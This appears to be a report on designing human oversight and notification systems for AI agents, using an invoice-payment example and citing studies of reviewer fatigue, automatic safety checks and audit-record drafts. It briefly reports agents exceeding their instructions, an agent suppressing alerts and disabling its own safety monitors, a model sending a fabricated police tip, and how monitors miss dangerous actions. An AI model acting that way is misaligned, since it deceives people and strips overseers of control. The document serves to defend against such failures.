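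In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action let through about 40% of those seven. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of consequence, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but this group let through about 60% of the seven actions.

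Fewer interruptions therefore didn't make people stricter. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and a person approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Eighteen actions are too few to exhaust anyone. Some participants may have liked what the agent proposed. Yan acknowledges that the groups differed in more than the number of requests.

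*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for later studies, that developers read requests less closely as a session goes on. Anthropic's data support this hypothesis but don't settle it. None of this research involved lost sessions. A developer can approve a request with one click, but an operator who must enter the bank's confirmation number can't close a case that way. The equivalent habit for operators would be marking cases "harmless" without phoning the bank.

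### The model in *Oversight Has a Capacity*

*Oversight Has a Capacity* models what happens when reviewers get worse as requests accumulate. A guard program gives each action an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the others go to a reviewer. At the ℓth review, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

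*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. If *C* is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th and one in five from the 65th onwards.

The data are 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be hard to judge. The author labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. A dangerous action can get through if the guard allows it or the tired reviewer approves it.

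| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part in the study. The author simulated the reviewer with the formula above, which was assumed instead of fitted to human data. A separate test of whether reviewers agree on what is risky used a language model playing three characters, who agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The paper discloses these limits. Its main result follows from the assumption that reliability falls with load, so it can't be evidence for that assumption. The simulated reviewer never rests, and it starts out perfectly reliable, unlike Anthropic's testers.

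By the same formula, whether automatic checks or reading every notice is safer at the invoice company depends on the operator's capacity, *C*. Suppose one operator had to read all 60 daily notices, with the three harmful ones placed at random. If her capacity is 25, she misses 21% of the harmful ones, or 0.63 a day. Automatic checks would leave her 18 notices, which is within her capacity. In the earlier example the checks wrongly cleared 10% of harmful cases, or 0.3 a day, so they are safer than having her read everything. If her capacity is 50, she misses about 2% of the harmful notices, and reading everything is safer. The two options are equally safe at a capacity of 36, but nobody has measured operators' actual capacity for this kind of work.

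The paper excludes tasks with an objective answer, such as detecting bank fraud, because a company can check both people and software against the right answer and use whichever does better. A lost payment is closer to those tasks, since the bank's records normally show what happened. The company could therefore measure *C* for its own operators instead of assuming it.

### Removing duplicates and raising thresholds

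Removing duplicates is the remedy that best fits the hospital data, although Ancker and colleagues didn't test it directly. For a typical clinician, a quarter of the reminders and nearly a third of the drug warnings were repeats for the same patient within a year. If a clinician overrode a reminder the first time, the chance of overriding each repeat was 87.9%.

Merging notices is risky because a later notice can look like a repeat but contain new information. Suppose an operator learns that the session paying invoice 2318 has lost contact, and two hours later the bank reports two debits. Software that drops further notices about invoice 2318 would hide the duplicate payment. The company should merge notices only when the session, the payment reference and the known facts are the same, and alert the operator again if any of them changes.

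Raising the threshold for a notice removes the least serious cases and so improves precision, which should reduce operators' distrust. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before irrelevant ones were retired and 86% afterward. This gain is modest and comes from a before-and-after comparison.

Such decisions can stay in place for years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for spotting suspicious activity on computers. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers can add an exclusion, which stops it from alerting in a particular circumstance. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the only ones in the collection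 covering an attack technique.

Many of these exclusions are probably sensible, and the study doesn't show how many attacks they hid. But by choosing a suitable filename, an attacker without special access could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions that depend on a file's location or name. Someone is responsible for adding an exclusion when the noise starts, but no one is responsible for removing it later.

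An invoice company might decide that payments under 100 euros don't need a notice. If an agent then lost contact while repeating a 90-euro payment 300 times, the company would pay out 27,000 euros without anyone being alerted. A limit on total payments per supplier would catch this case. To catch cases nobody has thought of, the company should give each exclusion an owner and an expiry date, so that someone has to decide again whether to keep it.

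### Ranking, page limits and rotation

Ranking puts the notices with the greatest expected harm first without removing any, but it has had little testing. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* finds that tiered alerts have proved feasible, but only in single-site studies.

When operators handle notices in ranked order, the lowest-ranked ones can go unread indefinitely. If 18 notices arrive each day and operators have time for 15, three go unread, and new arrivals with higher ranks keep them at the bottom. The share of notices still awaiting a decision reveals this backlog, which average response time misses because it leaves out notices that never got a response. Moving each notice up as it ages helps, and so does opening a few low-ranked ones at random, since the ranking may be wrong.

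A limit on pages per shift protects operators' sleep and keeps pages rare enough to be taken seriously. Google's limit of two incidents per shift is based on experience, not an experiment. If the invoice company's four daily pages arrive at random, a hard limit of two per 12-hour shift would block about one page a day, or 27%. Half of the company's pages concern harmful sessions, so the limit would block one of these roughly every other day. A third page in a shift should go to a second person instead of waiting for the next shift.

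Rotation gives operators rest, but Anthropic's figures suggest the benefit is limited, since replacing every tired tester with a fresh one would have raised the share of dangerous commands they refused to about 17%. Rotation also doesn't reduce distrust, because each new operator sees the same false alarms. It can also hide patterns that span shifts. If one operator sees a lost payment to an unfamiliar account on Monday and another sees a similar one on Tuesday, each may treat it as an isolated dropped connection. Automatically searching for related open cases whenever a notice opens would show the second operator both payments.

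### A second AI system to sort notices

A second AI system can read every notice and pass on only those that look serious. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check blocked 89% of the same planted commands and did no worse in long sessions. When the testers and the check disagreed, the check was right 800 times and the testers were right six times.

Anthropic's earlier post reports worse results. The check let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The check has two stages. The first stage alone let through only 6.6% but also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced those false alarms to 0.4% but caused most of the extra misses.

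In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A system that sorts lost sessions could make a similar mistake. For example, it might rank a notice low because a clerk approved invoice 2318, although that approval has no bearing on whether the bank paid twice.

Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from its automated check so that the agent can't persuade the check to approve something. The invoice company should likewise give its sorter the logs and the bank's responses, but not the agents' messages. The sorter should also run on a different service from the agents, because otherwise one outage could cause many lost sessions and also stop the sorter from ranking them. If the sorter doesn't respond, notices should go to people unsorted.

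### Planted test cases

Planting invented problem cases among the real cases may make operators look harder, because they would find something wrong more often. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

This is an argument by analogy. Anthropic used its planted command to measure attention, not to improve it, and its study doesn't show whether testers who learned of their mistake did better afterwards. Planted cases also take time from real ones, 20 minutes each at the invoice company's rate, and they can do harm if an operator mistakes a real case for a drill. She should have to settle every case as if it were real and learn only afterwards if it was planted, and a planted payment must never reach the bank.

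### Whether to suppress any notice

Someone who takes the mandatory notification rule seriously would worry about most of these remedies. If nobody can opt out of notification, nobody should be able to opt everyone out by setting a threshold or training a sorter. The person who adjusts the filter is often the one woken at night by its alerts, and so may have a reason to filter out too many. The history of SigmaHQ's exclusions supports this worry.

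The opposing view is that an unread notice provides no oversight, and may be worse than none if a company cites it as proof that people are in control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that having a person in the loop is meaningful only if that person can independently see what is happening, and that complacency and mental overload interfere with this. Too many permission requests can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

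Keeping a permanent record of every unknown session partly answers the objection to suppressing notices, and the concern about volume is justified for pages. The two sides still disagree about the queue, where a notice can technically satisfy the rule but go unread for a month. If a company can't keep up with its queue, no filter setting will work well, because each one either hides harmful cases or buries them among other notices, but the company can still change how many sessions end up there.

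### Fewer agents or narrower permissions

Suppose the invoice company's operators can settle 18 cases a day, and a faulty update doubles the share of sessions that end in an unknown state to 6%. If automatic checks settle the same proportion as before, 36 cases a day reach the operators. The company could bring this back to 18 by running 1,000 sessions a day instead of 2,000 until it finds the fault. The other invoices would wait or go to clerks. The department that wanted the agents would bear that burden, whereas leaving cases unread would mostly hurt suppliers.

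Narrower permissions may work as well with less effort. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a bounded environment in which the agent can take everyday actions without approval but must stop for review before riskier ones. In an illustrative snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside that boundary. Of the 720 that crossed it, an AI reviewer refused seven, and three ended with a question to a person.

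Taking a permission away from an agent can create work for a person. If agents could only prepare payments and a clerk had to release each one, 2,000 releases a day at 30 seconds each would take nearly 17 hours, and the clerk might soon release them out of habit. It would be better to let agents pay only through banks that recognise a repeated reference number, because a program can then settle payments whose outcome is unknown. *From Delegation to Action Approval* similarly recommends checkpoints for coding agents, so that people can undo an action instead of having to catch every mistake beforehand.

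The choice of agent also affects how much work people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without supervision differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 2,000 sessions a day, that is a difference of 192 reviews. The same paper cites a survey of 86 systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The survey doesn't show that companies chose short runs to match their staff's capacity, or that short runs work better.

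*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, distinguishes safeguards that slow the growth of the supervisory load from those that only reduce its current size. If the invoice company's sessions grow by 10% a month, a filter that halves the notices will see them return to their previous level in about seven months. Hiring has the same weakness, because staff numbers rise in steps while the load compounds. The proposal recommends putting a price on review capacity. The invoice company could charge each department for the operator time its lost sessions take, giving the department a reason to fix a faulty agent before adding more.

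Tying agents to human capacity creates two problems. If too many notices shut agents down, the people who depend on the agents will want fewer notices, and the quickest way to get them is to raise the threshold for sending one. The limit should therefore count recorded unknown sessions instead of notices, because no filter can reduce that count. An attacker could also cause lost sessions to stop the company from paying anyone, so the company needs a separate limit for each group of agents.

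The way an agent is stopped can also add to the operators' backlog. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automatic check stops the agent after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, and asks the user what to do. If the session is running unattended, the software ends the process. Doing so halfway through a payment could leave operators with another session in an unknown state. When the queue is full, the company should stop starting new sessions and let healthy ones finish. Jarmak describes the same approach for overloaded software, where limiting new work and reserving capacity for recovery keeps the two from competing.

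## Testing and auditing the notification system

A day without notices can mean that every session ended well, or that the notices aren't getting through. To find out which, the company has to cause failures on purpose and check that someone receives a notice for each one. It also has to keep measuring how the system handles real failures.

### Five fault tests

The tests need a stand-in for the bank, a program that accepts and records payment instructions but moves no money. Testers can then compare its record with the monitor's findings. A script should usually replace the agent as well, because it can fail at the same point every time. AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce, as ExecutiveGov notes in its account of the NIST workshop. The tests should use the real monitor, paging service and rota.

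1. Kill a session after a side effect. The stand-in makes the payment, and the tester ends the process before it can log the result. Under the three-miss rule, the monitor should open a record within 90 seconds. It should then suspend the session's credential, look up the payment reference and close the case as paid. The stand-in should have received one instruction, and nobody should get a page.
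2. Cut the session's network. The tester disconnects the running process just after it sends the instruction, and reconnects it ten minutes later. The monitor should respond as it did in the first test. When the session returns and tries to continue, its credential should no longer work.
3. Drop the reply from the target system. The stand-in makes the payment but sends no confirmation, and status queries time out. Heartbeats continue, so only the missing confirmation reveals the problem. The monitor should lock the invoice and send a notice that the outcome is unknown. Nothing should pay the invoice again.
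4. Disable one message channel. The tester repeats the third test for an invoice due that day, so that it produces a page, and blocks the paging app. The system should log the failed delivery and phone the on-call operator before it tries anyone else.
5. Leave the first person in the chain unavailable. The on-call operator agrees beforehand to ignore the page, and the head of payments doesn't know it is a test. With a 15-minute limit, the head of payments should receive the page no later than 15 minutes and 30 seconds after the first notice. The log should show both attempts and name the person who acknowledged the page.

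Small changes to these tests expose other faults. In the second test, the tester can cut only the link to the monitor, so the session could keep making payments unless the suspension works. In the third, the stand-in can discard the instruction instead of making the payment. The company receives no reply in either case, so the notice should report the same thing. If one notice reads "probably paid" and the other "payment failed", the monitor is reporting more than the evidence supports. In the fourth, the paging app can accept the message and then lose it. No error appears, so the missing acknowledgement has to trigger the next step in the escalation chain.

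A single passed test is weak evidence, because a system that fails to notify anyone one time in 20 will still pass 95% of single tests. After 30 passes in a row, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 10%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% takes about 300 passes in a row. The first three tests can run automatically that often. Nobody will tolerate 300 test pages at night, so evidence about how people respond has to come mostly from real pages.

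The US practices of October 2026 recommend drills and deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors, though they don't prescribe these five tests. After an incident, organisations should check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents, according to The National Law Review. They can test the improved controls by replaying the incident to see whether the controls would have caught it. The invoice company could replay every lost session its monitor missed. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies accept the use of AI systems to attack the controls, but only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems. That would allow such attacks on the stand-in but probably not on a live bank connection.

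### What to measure

Five measures cover the path from a lost session to a settled one:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can make it look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unknown sessions that produced a notice | Sessions with a notice, divided by all sessions that automatic checks couldn't settle | Leaving out sessions that the monitor never noticed |
| Time to acknowledgement | From the first notice until a person takes responsibility | Leaving out notices that nobody answered |
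| Time to a settled outcome | From the session's last sign of life until there is evidence of what happened | Treating "closed, outcome unknown" as settled |
| Age of the oldest open case | Time since the last sign of life of the oldest unsettled session | Closing old cases without evidence |
| Share wrongly cleared | Harmful cases that software or people closed as harmless, divided by all harmful cases | Dividing by all cleared cases instead |

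The last measure can depend heavily on the denominator. In the earlier example, automatic checks wrongly cleared 0.3 cases a day, which is 10% of the harmful cases but only 0.7% of the cleared ones. A program can look for these errors by comparing every closed payment case with the bank statement a few days later. Complaints from suppliers will reveal others.

The company should start its time measures from the last sign that the session was running. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of completion, but a limit like that gives no assurance about a session that never completes.

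The age of the oldest open case also covers only cases that someone has opened. TechRadar cites a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police, sent by one of Anthropic's models, that went undetected for 72 days. A list of open cases could have shown no problem during that time.

### Why the company needs an independent count

The monitor can't calculate the first measure because it has no record of the sessions it missed. The company needs an independent count of sessions started and ended. The service that issues credentials is a good source for the starts, since a session can't pay anyone without a credential. End records should go into a store that neither the agents nor the monitor can edit.

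Suppose 2,000 sessions started on Tuesday and 1,990 have an end record. Operators received 6 notices, each about a different one of the 10 sessions without an end record, and automatic checks settled none of the other 4. Those 4 are unaccounted for, and the share that produced a notice is 60%. If the company had used the monitor's own list, it would have counted only 6 unknown sessions, all with notices, and reported 100%.

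The company should match sessions by identifier instead of just subtracting totals. If two of the six notices had been sent for sessions that did have an end record, perhaps because the bank hadn't confirmed a payment, six sessions would be unaccounted for. With a three-hour limit on sessions, the count should wait until 3 a.m., because about 167 of Tuesday's sessions would still be running normally at midnight.

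Someone then has to trace the four sessions. The monitor may not have detected them, the notices may have failed to go out, or the sessions may have ended normally and their end records been lost. The bank's records can show whether each session made a payment. They also help check the count of starts, because a payment that matches no known session suggests that an agent ran without being registered.

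### A watchdog for the notifier

Like a crashed agent, a crashed notifier can't report its own failure, and waiting for an unusually long silence is too slow a way to detect it. If a working notifier sends an average of 18 notices a day, at random times around the clock, nearly half of all hours pass without one. Even an eight-hour period would pass without a notice about once in 400 times by chance.

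A watchdog, a separate program that checks on the notifier, can find the fault much sooner. The notifier sends a test message every five minutes through the normal paging service to an address that the watchdog reads. If two consecutive messages fail to arrive, the watchdog contacts the on-call operator through a different service. This test is better than checking that the notifier is running, because a notifier can run with an empty list of recipients.

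The watchdog should run on different machines from the notifier and, unlike the one in Jarmak's system, use its own records. The watchdog can fail too, so the notifier should check it, and a person should regularly check both. For example, the incoming on-call operator could acknowledge a test page at the start of each shift, with the outgoing operator staying on duty until then. This also catches a dead phone or an outdated rota.

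While the notifier is down, the company should not start new sessions that can move money, because the fault that stopped the notifier may also be cutting off agents, which could leave far more sessions than usual in an unknown state. At the usual 3% rate, with 83 new sessions an hour, an hour's outage would produce only two or three unknown outcomes, and automatic checks would settle most of them.

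### Keeping agents away from the settings

A working notifier is useless if an agent has removed the recipients or raised the threshold for sending a notice. In October 2026, an agent at OpenAI similarly suppressed alerts to the security team, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

Telling agents not to touch the notification settings isn't enough, because they can misread instructions. The invoice company should keep the recipients, thresholds and time limits in an account that no agent's credential can open. Two people should have to approve any change, and the system should notify both the old and new recipients so that anyone removed from the list finds out.

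Testers can check this protection by using an agent's credential to try to remove a recipient. The attempt should fail and trigger an alert. The logs need similar protection. TechRadar's article recommends keeping records out of the agent's reach and relying on the log of the system that received the agent's request.

### The Governance Audit Record draft

*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a standard record of what happened in a session and how people responded. GAR is a companion to the Human Escalation Mechanism, and both are individual Internet-Drafts. Version 06 of GAR is dated 26 August 2026 and expires on 27 February 2027. In the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, a participant suggested that an early version was relevant to a proposed group on agent auditing, but that isn't an endorsement.

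Under GAR, the governing component writes and signs a session record whenever a session closes, and it can't confirm the closure until it has stored the record. The record covers:

- when the session opened and closed, and the reason it closed
- what the agent declared it would do, and each change of state that followed
- each escalation, with its trigger, the person's decision and the seconds from trigger to resolution
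- a count of escalations, automatic approvals and missing explanations

Sato recommends keeping these records for at least 12 months, which is longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs.

GAR also has a completion-state field with the values "clean", "partial" and "unknown". The component fills it in when someone revokes the session's authority. If the state is partial or unknown, the component must record the last committed action and any irreversible ones, set a deadline for a decision, and start an escalation immediately. The escalation draft's list of triggers lacks this mandatory notice. However, a session that simply times out gets a session record with no completion state. The invoice company's monitor should therefore revoke the authority of every lost session, which also stops the agent from acting.

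Even then, one field fits the invoice case badly. The component must enter yes or no for whether the session took irreversible actions, and neither answer is justified when the bank hasn't replied.

GAR numbers sessions in order as they open. If records exist for sessions 1,203 and 1,205 but not for 1,204, session 1,204 is either still open or missing its record. Sato advises waiting to see whether a gap closes and limiting repeated alerts about gaps, because an attacker could create false gaps until people stopped paying attention. An independent count is still needed because the same component issues the numbers and writes the records, so an agent started outside it gets no number and leaves no gap.

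Auditors receive separate alerts about serious events, including when an escalation chain ends without anyone responding. The component logs when it raises each alert, when it delivers it and when an auditor acknowledges it. It must refuse any configuration that puts an auditor in an escalation chain, so that people can't suppress findings about their own decisions.

Sato acknowledges that GAR can't fully protect against an attacker who takes over the governing component. Such an attacker could sign false records that pass every check. At the lower two of GAR's three levels of protection, its guarantee against suppression is "probabilistic at best" in this situation. The highest level requires secure hardware and a copy of each session record in an outside log. The design is still changing, and version 05 fixed a flaw that could in principle have let different sets of records produce the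 same digital fingerprint.

### What a complete log can't prove about a review

The escalation draft on the IETF's website describes GAR as a permanent record "that oversight occurred and what was decided". Such a record doesn't show that the person decided carefully. Suppose an operator marks a lost payment as harmless eight minutes after the page. She may have spent those minutes on the phone to the bank or doing something unrelated, and the log would show the same decision and delay either way. A long delay therefore isn't good evidence of care, although a decision made in three seconds is good evidence of carelessness.

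GAR also counts decisions that lack a required explanation, but a stock phrase passes as an explanation. By contrast, an auditor can check a bank confirmation number with the bank.

To measure how often operators decide cases wrongly, the company could have a second reviewer settle a random sample of closed cases without seeing the operator's decision. The second reviewer should check the bank's records instead of rereading the operator's notes, which could lead them to repeat the operator's mistake. Reviewing one case daily would take about 20 minutes a day and produce 365 results in a year, enough to estimate an error rate of 5% to within about two percentage points. The company can also plant test cases whose answers it already knows.
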